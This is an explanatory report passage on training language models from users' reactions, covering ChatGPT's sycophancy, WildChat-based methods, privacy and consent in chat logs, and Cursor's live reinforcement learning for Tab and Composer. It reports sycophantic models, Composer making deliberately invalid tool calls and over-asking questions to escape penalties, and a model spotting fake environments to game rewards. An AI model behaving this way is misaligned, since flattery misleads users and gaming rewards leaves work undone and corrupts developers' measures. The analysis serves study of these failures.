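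Problems continued after OpenAI went back to GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, and the reporting does not establish that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused any of these cases.

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the company's own measurements, in which the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of prompts, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. OpenAI measured sycophancy directly in these tests instead of inferring its absence from users' approval, so the tests could have exposed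 a model like April's, provided that the method for recognising sycophancy was sound.

Some users complained that GPT-5 felt cold. OpenAI made it warmer, with touches such as "Good question". Its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut inadequate responses by 65 to 80 per cent. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The new tests made sycophancy easier to see, but OpenAI still had a commercial reason to tolerate some of it.

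Other developers' models are still sycophantic. In May 2026, Willison quoted figures from Anthropic, whose automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The Russian article *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, November 2026) reported on a Stanford study that retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

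## WildChat: learning from what users write next

A thumbs-down shows only that a user disliked an answer, while the user's next message often contains the reason. Researchers without access to a company's logs mostly study these follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with OpenAI's models.

### A million conversations, recorded with permission

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face's website, where anyone could use them free and without an account in return for sharing what they wrote. Visitors first had to accept an agreement that covered research, product development and sharing with third parties. A second window then asked them to confirm that their data could be published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team recorded 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages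 from 204,736 IP addresses.

These users are not typical of the public. Zhao and colleagues think that many worked in IT, because of where the chatbots were hosted, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make elsewhere. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5 per cent of users' messages as toxic. Only 41 per cent of the conversations went beyond the first answer, so most contain no user reply to learn from.

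Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. Of those that followed an answer, 55 per cent were new requests, 36 per cent were further attempts at the same request with feedback, such as a correction or clarification, and 7 per cent repeated the request without feedback. Under 2 per cent expressed praise or thanks.

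Other counts are much lower. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from WildChat, which found feedback in only about 4 per cent of conversations. Jin and colleagues counted messages rather than conversations, so a few long conversations with many retries could raise their figure. They also counted any refinement of a request as feedback. Much of what users write is vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". Sharma and colleagues built a chat interface that helps people explain what is wrong, and its 20 test users gave more frequent and better feedback than they did in ChatGPT, which suggests that the signal depends partly on the product's design.

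Praise is a risky signal as well as a rare one. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read examples and saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Recent methods have concentrated on complaints and corrections instead.

### Meta's method: rewrite the answer, then train on the pair

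Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). For example, a user might ask about the benefits of cycling to work, then reply, "Can you add some numbers?" The model uses this reply to rewrite its first answer with statistics. The two versions become a preference pair for DPO, with the rewrite preferred, so the model learns to include statistics the first time.

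Users differ in what they want from an answer, such as whether it includes statistics, so the researchers also had a model summarise each user's past conversations as a short "persona" and added it to the prompt during training. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer.

A second version of RLHI works without user complaints. The model writes 64 answers to a user's request, and a reward model scores them using the user's persona. The best and worst answers form a pair for online DPO. This is close to RLAIF, because a model predicts the user's preferences from their history.

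Both versions started from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with Llama's to avoid training on GPT's writing. The users' complaints were therefore about ChatGPT's answers, and some may not have applied to Llama's.

The next table separates the users' contribution from that of the rest of the method. In the user test, OpenAI's o3 model compared each answer with ChatGPT's original, taking the user's history into account.

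| Training | Wins in the user test | Wins on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on users' feedback or history. Feedback added 5.7 points in the user test but only half a point on AlpacaEval, where the judge is given no information about the user. Ten human participants preferred the answers of both RLHI models to the original model's, in 73 and 74 per cent of comparisons, but this test did not isolate the effect of users' feedback or history.

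Most of the improvement depended on filtering. Training on the unfiltered rewrites raised the score on the user test by only 2.5 points, compared with about 23 after filtering. Some users had given harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests, and the reward model removed many of the resulting pairs. Variety also helped, as data from 1,268 users produced a better model than the same amount from ten.

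### Self-distillation: each word before and after the reply

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues omit the rewrite. In one example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." A model that has seen this reply would be much less likely to add the extra words.

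The method measures that change. It calculates the probability of every token in the original answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with the user's reply added to it. The training signal for token $y_i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to the answer, $o$ is the user's reply and $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the reply raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.06. The signals are 0.25 and −2.3, so training makes "YES" a little more likely and the comma much less likely. The model learns to stop after one word. This is self-distillation, because the model with the reply in its prompt acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

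The method needs no reward model, AI judge or new answers. Irrelevant replies also have little effect. When a user who had asked for an email then asked for 27 times 4, the probabilities of the words in the email hardly changed. But when a user asked for an email to be more formal, words such as "Hey" and "Just" received strongly negative signals. Training on that reply makes the model write more formal work emails for everyone, including people who would have liked the first version.

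For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, which contains about 20,000 conversations. In around 6,000 of them, the user never replied. The remaining 14,000 produced about 50,000 interactions, each containing the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval is the only one of the four tests that doesn't use an AI judge.

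| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval (exact instructions) | Arena-Hard: hard prompts | Arena-Hard: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 to 46.1 | 81.9 to 83.2 | 9.0 to 7.8 | 8.0 to 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 to 51.9 | 83.9 to 85.0 | 14.0 to 15.5 | 13.7 to 16.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B, before DPO | 34.3 to 35.2 | 80.2 to 80.6 | 2.4 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 1.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 to 51.8 | 80.2 to 80.4 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 8.2 to 10.0 |

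The gains are mostly small. For Olmo 3, DPO on machine-made pairs had raised the AlpacaEval score by 16 points, while learning from users' replies raised it by about one point. Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts, which cover mathematics and programming. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret users' replies less reliably.

Training Qwen3-4B to imitate GPT's answers in the logs cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying those answers does not explain the improvement. Curating the conversations helped, though the method could work without it. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 2.6 when trained on curated ones, and lost 0.6 on hard prompts.

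Both this experiment and Meta's used stored logs, so neither was live RL, and WildChat users never used the resulting models. In a separate test, Kleine Buening and colleagues updated a model after each reply, using simulated users. After 50 interactions, the updated model's answers suited a simulated user's preferred style better than the original model's over 85 per cent of the time. They warn that a user could train the model with false feedback, because the method has no way to separate honest replies from attempts to steer the model.

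### Is the signal too noisy?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training a model. They took conversations in which users had complained and used GPT-4o mini to write better answers, giving it either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers.

With WildChat's conversations, including the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10 for Vicuna and from 5.77 to 6.32 for Mistral. It lowered scores on WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests from real users, from 28.0 to 23.4 for Vicuna and from 51.7 to 31.8 for Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow detailed instructions less closely.

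In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the way researchers evaluate the results. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so it would delete every account. A model then tried to improve the faulty answer, with or without simulated feedback on the error.

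Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86 per cent of errors without feedback and 96 per cent with it. Feedback helped the much smaller Qwen3-8B more, raising its share by about 32 percentage points. Even being told only that the answer was wrong helped, by 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. On complaints from real conversations, the share of problems resolved rose from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen.

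However, a stronger AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the answers Gemini 3 Flash wrote without feedback to those it wrote with feedback. Even when only the answer written with feedback fixed the planted error, the judge chose it just 55 per cent of the time. On real complaints, the figure was 34 per cent, although the judge could also declare a tie.

When a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the correct one at least 96 per cent of the time. But revisions made without feedback changed style more often, and those changes seem to have interfered with its judgement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model judged less accurately on problems it could not fix alone. An AI judge may therefore undervalue feedback when a user has supplied information the model lacked.

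This is convincing for the planted errors, where the right answer is known. The evidence from real conversations is weaker because the researchers measured success by whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the complaint. People's verdicts on real conversations also matched the automatic check poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

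Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train any models, although they expect their findings to apply to training. A biased judge could explain some of the fall on WildBench, but the same kind of judge gave higher scores on MT-Bench. The small gains on IFEval in the self-distillation experiment did not depend on a judge's preferences, and they suggest that users' replies contain a real but modest signal.

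### Separating corrections from preferences

Part of the dispute comes from treating every complaint as the same kind of evidence. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement rather than pointing out a mistake, and other people asking for pasta may want cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded such cases and kept only 48 per cent of the real feedback they had collected.

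*Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes a method, SLIFT, that uses both kinds. It splits each message into parts and compares them with the original request. A "Fix" is something every valid answer needs, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is an optional preference, such as an analogy about cooking. "Null" covers parts with nothing reliable to learn, including unrelated requests. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19 per cent of the parts as Fix, 43 per cent as Spec and 38 per cent as Null.

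SLIFT then trains two small add-ons to the same model. One learns the fixes by self-distillation and changes how the model normally answers. The other checks each finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests an optional refinement. With real users' feedback, this method raised a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's IFEval score by 3.8 points and its AlpacaEval score by 2.5. Training fixes and preferences together instead produced scores about two points lower on each test.

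The same researchers also compared real and simulated feedback. An AI annotator checked whether each piece of feedback was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific and actionable. Feedback from simulated users met all four conditions in 97.0 per cent of tasks, and feedback from real users did so in 50.4 per cent. Matching the two sets by task type hardly changed the gap. Experiments with simulated users, including the planted-error test, therefore probably overstate how much a company would gain from its own logs.

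Programmers leave a clearer signal, because they often correct the model's work themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded the code that developers at Tencent Cloud ended up with where a code-completion model had tried to fill a gap. They had another model trim this code to a suitable length, then trained the completion model to produce it. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. They call the final code "ground truth", which is too strong, since people also leave bugs in their files. But an edit is more informative than a reply of "wrong", because it shows what the user wanted instead.

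### Personal details in the logs

Users often reveal who they are when they explain what they want. Before publishing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in ten languages. They also replaced each IP address with a hash, a code that hides the address but is always the same for that address. Researchers can therefore link conversations that probably came from one person. Meta's personas depend on these links, which make personalised training possible but also weaken anonymity.

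Removing names and numbers from chat logs leaves a great deal of personal information behind. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found WildChat users pasting in private emails and text messages word for word, and revealing drug use and sexual preferences, which standard detection software misses. The people who wrote to those users had not agreed to have their messages collected. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model found personal information in 34.5 per cent of 1,242,109 user messages. Only 1.5 per cent stated the user's age and 0.3 per cent their gender. Users revealed most of the information while asking for help with money, health, education or relationships.

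Publication is also hard to reverse. The licence for WildChat-4.8M, a later release used in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), allows anyone to copy and reuse the data with attribution, and a user who regrets a conversation cannot withdraw copies that others have already made.

### Whether preference training memorises user data

A company that keeps its logs private can still expose them if its model learns to repeat them. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tested for this kind of memorisation in Google's Gemma models. The models were much less likely to memorise data used for the reward model or reinforcement learning than data used for imitation training. But most examples they memorised during imitation training stayed memorised through the later stages.

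Pappu and colleagues found that models trained directly on preference pairs with IPO, a relative of DPO with a fixed target, were more likely to repeat training data than models trained with RLHF. This is probably because IPO and DPO train the policy on the stored answers, whereas RLHF trains only the reward model on them. Training directly on Meta's rewrites would carry this risk whenever they repeat details from a user's messages.

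Newer work also finds that models can leak training data after preference training. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that membership inference attacks, which test whether a particular example was in the training data, can work on preference data used with DPO or PPO. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily reproduce data from their later training stages, and that searching only for near-exact copies misses most of this reproduced data.

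### Consent in commercial products

WildChat's users agreed to have their chats collected before they typed anything, whereas commercial products more often rely on an account setting. In August 2025, Anthropic asked people with personal Claude accounts to choose whether it could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. It would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they did not. The change did not cover business accounts or companies using Claude through the API.

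GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would train on data from people with individual Copilot plans, including their prompts and code snippets, unless they opted out. This began on 24 April and excluded business and enterprise plans. Cursor does not train on the code of users who turn on its privacy mode. Opting out protects people who know about the setting, but the company still gets data from everyone who never looks for it. Excluding business customers protects their code but leaves much professional work out of the training data.

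In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data. If a company relies on consent, users can withdraw it at any time. If it relies on its own "legitimate interests", users can object, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the users' interests. In either case, users can then usually ask the company to erase the data.

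Deleting a stored chat is simple, but removing its influence from a trained model usually is not. The European Data Protection Board, which represents national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must consider how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase the model. Evidence of memorisation therefore affects a company's legal position as well as its users' privacy. A company that trains in batches can remove an objector's chats before the next run, but one that retrains every few hours may already have used them.

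## Cursor: training a model on the users it is serving

The code editor Cursor has applied live RL to two models. Tab completes code as a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. Cursor's users go on to use the models that their feedback trains, unlike WildChat's users.

### Tab: when to suggest and when to stay silent

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. If Tab shows the prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or ignore it. Jackson and colleagues report in their post on Tab that it handles over 400 million requests a day. Hearts on Meta AI were rare, but every suggestion Tab shows produces a signal, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't.

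Wrong suggestions are distracting, and better predictions solve only part of the problem. The code so far often doesn't contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do next, and Tab should then show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, handled this in 2022 with a separate filter. A small statistical model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing, so it made showing nothing one of the actions that the reward covers.

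In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. A policy that maximises the reward will therefore show the 40 per cent suggestion and hold back the 10 per cent one, although nobody has trained it to estimate the chance of acceptance. Rewards of $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one would put the threshold at any chosen value $t$.

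Cursor chooses the threshold itself rather than learning it from users' reactions. At a threshold of 25 per cent, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated, because it also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of Tab's ability to jump to another place in the code and suggest more edits there.

### The policy gradient

A rejection doesn't tell Cursor what Tab should have suggested. Policy gradient methods can learn from the reward alone, as long as the policy acts with some randomness. They rely on a theorem about the average reward $J$:

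$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what Tab does (show a particular suggestion or nothing), $R$ is the reward and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ makes that action more likely. Multiplying this term by the reward makes the change larger when the reward is large and reverses it when the reward is negative. The average over many users estimates the direction in which the average reward rises fastest.

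Suppose that in some situation Tab shows a suggestion half the time, and users accept it 40 per cent of the times it is shown. For simplicity, let a single number $z$ control the policy, so that the probability of showing the suggestion is $\sigma(z)$ and $z$ starts at 0. At $z = 0$, raising $z$ increases the log-probability of showing the suggestion at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the log-probability of showing nothing at the same rate.

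| What happens | How often | Reward | Push on $z$ | Frequency × push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tab shows it, the user accepts | 20% | 0.75 | +0.375 | +0.0750 |
| Tab shows it, the user rejects | 30% | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.0375 |
| Tab shows nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is +0.0375, so training makes the suggestion more likely even though most users reject it. If the acceptance rate were 10 per cent, the total would be −0.0375, and training would make Tab show it less often.

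### Why Tab needs fresh reactions

The average in the formula covers only the current policy's actions, so each update makes the existing data out of date. Suppose updates driven by other situations have cut the chance of showing the suggestion above from 50 to 10 per cent. The correct push is now 0.0135. The old data still contain the suggestion in half of all cases, so they would give 0.0675, five times the correct value. The size of the error varies across millions of situations, so the total may even point the wrong way. Developers can correct for this by weighting old examples according to how much their probability has changed, but the estimate gets noisier as the policy moves further from the one that produced the data.

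Weighting can't recover reactions to suggestions that the old version never made. In particular, when Tab shows nothing, Cursor doesn't find out whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. If Tab wrongly stopped making suggestions in some situation altogether, no later reaction would correct it. The method therefore relies on Tab sometimes showing suggestions it would do better to withhold, which means extra interruptions for users.

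Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next update. At the average rate, Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The data may not need to be this fresh, since Lanchantin and colleagues found that slightly stale answers worked nearly as well in their experiments with DPO.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The resulting Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28 per cent higher. Cursor does not say whether the 28 per cent is relative or in percentage points, but a relative increase is the more natural reading. In that case the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01.

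If users accepted 30 per cent of the old model's suggestions, they accepted 300 of every 1,000 and rejected 700. The new model would make 790 suggestions in the same period, of which users would accept 38.4 per cent, or 303, and reject 487. Programmers would get about the same amount of help with 30 per cent fewer unwanted suggestions, which is what the reward was meant to achieve.

These figures count suggestions, not the code in them. A model can raise its accept rate by offering shorter and safer completions. Cursor's full reward accounts for size, which may discourage this, but the company doesn't report how much code people accepted. A programmer may also accept a suggestion and then rewrite it. Tencent's Echo avoided that problem by training on the code developers ended up with.

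Small choices in the software determine what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same idea, built on the coding assistant Continue. The system records a rejection when the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. If someone read a long suggestion for 11 seconds before accepting it, the system would record a rejection, so the rule could teach a model to prefer code that people can read quickly.

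### Composer: a new version every five hours

Judging Composer is harder because no single keypress marks success. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it may read several files, run commands in the terminal, change the code and explain the result. Cursor has published little about how it turns users' behaviour into a reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led Cursor's research on Composer 2, says only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output.

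Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour training cycle in their post on Composer. Software in the editor records what users do, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of their interactions with the current version into rewards. It then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and runs a set of tests on the updated version. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle leaves time for four releases a day.

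One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that CursorBench tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median task description is only 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench. In one task, the agent gets a short complaint about a program that reports failure although its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent must work out from the code and logs that a build tool is at fault.

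A test like this can catch a sudden decline more easily than a slow one. If Cursor compared each version only with the one before and ignored drops of less than a point, four updates in a day could each lower the score by 0.3 points and still pass, for a total drop of 1.2 points. The benchmark can also leak into the training data. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it had accidentally trained that later model on an old copy of its codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

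Cursor also A/B tested live RL on Composer 1.5, which it served through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not report margins of error, the number of participants or the length of the test. Cursor has so much traffic, however, that chance is probably not the main concern. If 60 per cent of edits stayed in the codebase before and the increase is relative, the new figure is 61.4 per cent. About 10,000 independent edits per version would be enough to make that difference statistically significant. Edits by the same programmer are not independent, so the test would need more than 10,000, but Cursor could probably still collect enough.

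The first two measures are harder to interpret than the drop in latency, although a faster answer isn't necessarily a better one. The share of edits that users keep can rise because the edits are better, or because the model avoids difficult ones. Users can send fewer dissatisfied messages because they are happier, or because they give up without complaining.

### Two ways to escape a penalty

Composer learned to avoid difficult work in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or access the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so those examples couldn't earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

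Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. If Composer has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at a task, a genuine attempt has an average reward of −0.6. A broken tool call has no reward or penalty, because Cursor discards the example, so it is the better choice when the chance of success is below 50 per cent. Training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to broken calls. Discarding faulty examples is an ordinary way to clean a fixed dataset, but here Composer's own behaviour determined which examples were discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as failures.

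Composer's second, subtler habit was to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it can't be penalised for code it hasn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than editing. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share, though it has not published the new formula.

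Tab also gets a reward of zero when it makes no suggestion. That works because the programmer hasn't asked for one and loses little when none appears. Composer's users have asked for a change, so avoiding the work is a failure even if no bad code results. Meta had the opposite problem with its AI characters, whose users tended not to give clarifying questions a thumbs-up. A reward based on users' behaviour can therefore produce too many questions or too few, depending on how the developer calculates it.

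### Is every reward hack a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a greater risk in live RL. The policy can exploit a weakness anywhere in the system, from how Cursor collects data to how it calculates the reward. But they argue that hacks are also harder to hide, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving.

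Neither of the two examples fits this description well. People who received a broken tool call probably noticed the failure, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so any complaint about them had no effect on training. The clarifying questions may not have bothered individual users, because each question could look reasonable by itself. The problem was how often Composer asked them, which could be seen only by tracking the editing rate across many users. A hack becomes a useful bug report when users notice the fault and the company tracks a measure that reveals it.

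Users miss some faults in code. If Composer left a security hole in a login page, the page would still work and the programmer might well keep the edit. Live RL would then reward the insecure code. Cursor's tests might catch the habit, but only if they included similar cases. Jackson and colleagues are right that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want, but the rewards that Composer exploited did not capture that.

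The contrast with simulation is also overstated, because simulated training can expose bad habits without real users. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes two that appeared during such training. The model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor's staff were monitoring its behaviour and added rewards to discourage such habits.

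### Simulated sessions and real ones

Composer learned most of its skills before live RL began. For Composer 2, Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. It trained the model further on code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Each session ran on its own virtual machine, with the same kinds of tools the model would have in the real product. Cursor's system could start more than 500 of these machines per second in each cluster.

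Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 per cent on CursorBench, the previous Cursor model, Composer 1.5, scored 44.2 per cent, and Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent. The changes of 2 to 3 per cent in the live A/B test look modest beside Composer 2's gain on the benchmark, although part of that gain came from the extra training on code, and a benchmark score can't be compared directly with an A/B test. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped build Cursor's training system, called live RL "the cherry on top" in the Sequoia Capital interview.

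Simulation gives a clearer signal because the model can attempt the same task many times. Suppose it makes 16 attempts, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 12 succeed, the average is 0.75, and subtracting it makes each success count as +0.25 and each failure as −0.75. On a harder task where only two succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success gets more credit, +0.875. A real user's request normally produces one attempt. If the user is happy, Cursor can't tell from that session whether Composer did unusually well or the task was easy, so it needs large batches to average out such differences.

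| | Simulated training | Live RL |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each request | Several | Usually one |
| Source of the reward | Checks that Cursor designs | Users' behaviour, as Cursor interprets it |
| Age of the data | Some comes from slightly older versions | All or nearly all comes from the current version |
| Result of a bad attempt | Wasted computing time | A worse experience for a user |

Without real users, Cursor also has to decide how much delay people will tolerate. Composer 2's simulated training subtracts a penalty for effort, which combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns into a single quantity $x$:

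$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The settings $k$ and $q$ control the curve. If $k$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.5, the model loses 2 points for the first 3 units of effort. Going from 15 to 24 units loses it another 2 points, although that is three times as much extra effort. The model therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly but can keep working on hard ones. Cursor also wrote rewards for coding style and communication, and penalised habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Each of these rules is a guess about what users like, and users' behaviour could help to test it.

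A simulation can also differ from real use in ways that the model learns to recognise. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model sometimes works out that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks to get a better reward. Live RL avoids this mismatch because the model trains on real user sessions. It also removes the need to simulate the user, which Jackson and colleagues consider much harder than simulating the computer. The research on WildChat supports their view, since simulated users gave far clearer and more relevant feedback than real ones.

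### What free labels cost

Cursor pays nothing for each reaction. If Tab showed a suggestion for only one request in ten, users would supply 40 million reactions a day. Buying that many human labels at Lambert's estimate of a dollar each would cost $40 million a day, which no company could afford. This comparison overstates the advantage of live RL, because a labeller who has studied two answers provides more information than a programmer who ignores a suggestion.

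The expense comes from using the reactions fast enough, for which Cursor needs software to record them, data pipelines to process them and a way to deploy a new model several times a day. A full copy of Composer 2 is about a terabyte. Cursor and Fireworks send only the changed weights to the computers that run the model, which Dzhulgakov said might cut the data to a twentieth. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and those computers stop for about 30 seconds to load the new weights. Cursor built this system for simulated training and also uses it for live RL.

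Waiting for users also wastes computing power. In simulated training, one group of GPUs produces new sessions while another updates the model, and both can run continuously because Cursor accepts data from slightly older versions of the model. Live RL uses data from the current version, so the GPUs that update the model sit idle while users respond. Cassano called the method "pretty inefficient" currently and said each update has to be very large.

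Live RL also has a downside for users, who get worse help with their work when a version of the model behaves strangely. Dzhulgakov compared it to running A/B tests on them. Cursor therefore can't use live RL to build a model from scratch, because the model has to be good enough to attract users before their reactions can improve it. Users who turn on privacy mode also reduce the amount of data available.

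A company with Cursor's traffic may still recover the investment, because a specialised model can be much cheaper to run. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites tests in which Composer 2.5, in its fast mode, cost an average of $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Code using Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort. These savings come from Cursor's whole approach to training, and the tests do not show how much live RL contributed.

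Smaller companies would find the method harder to use, and Cursor may run into the same difficulty with its plan to adapt Composer to particular organisations. An organisation that provides a thousandth of the traffic would take almost seven months to produce as much data as Cursor now collects in five hours. A version of Composer adapted to that organisation would have to learn from much smaller batches, with noisier results, or rely mainly on what Composer had learned from everyone else.

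### Why code suits the method, and what longer tasks change

Programmers often reveal what they think of an answer by what they do with it. Tab gets this signal within seconds, and Composer usually gets it within an hour of suggesting an edit. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, and have a practical reason to remove it if it doesn't. Pleasant wording probably earns less reward here than in a chatbot, where a user may have no easy way to check the advice. Programming is also unusually easy to simulate, so live RL only has to add what the simulation lacks.

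The short delay has a drawback, because some faults take weeks to appear. If a programmer discovered a bug a month after the model's edit, Cursor could have released more than 140 new versions in the meantime, at one every five hours. By then, training would already have counted the edit as a success and made similar code more likely.

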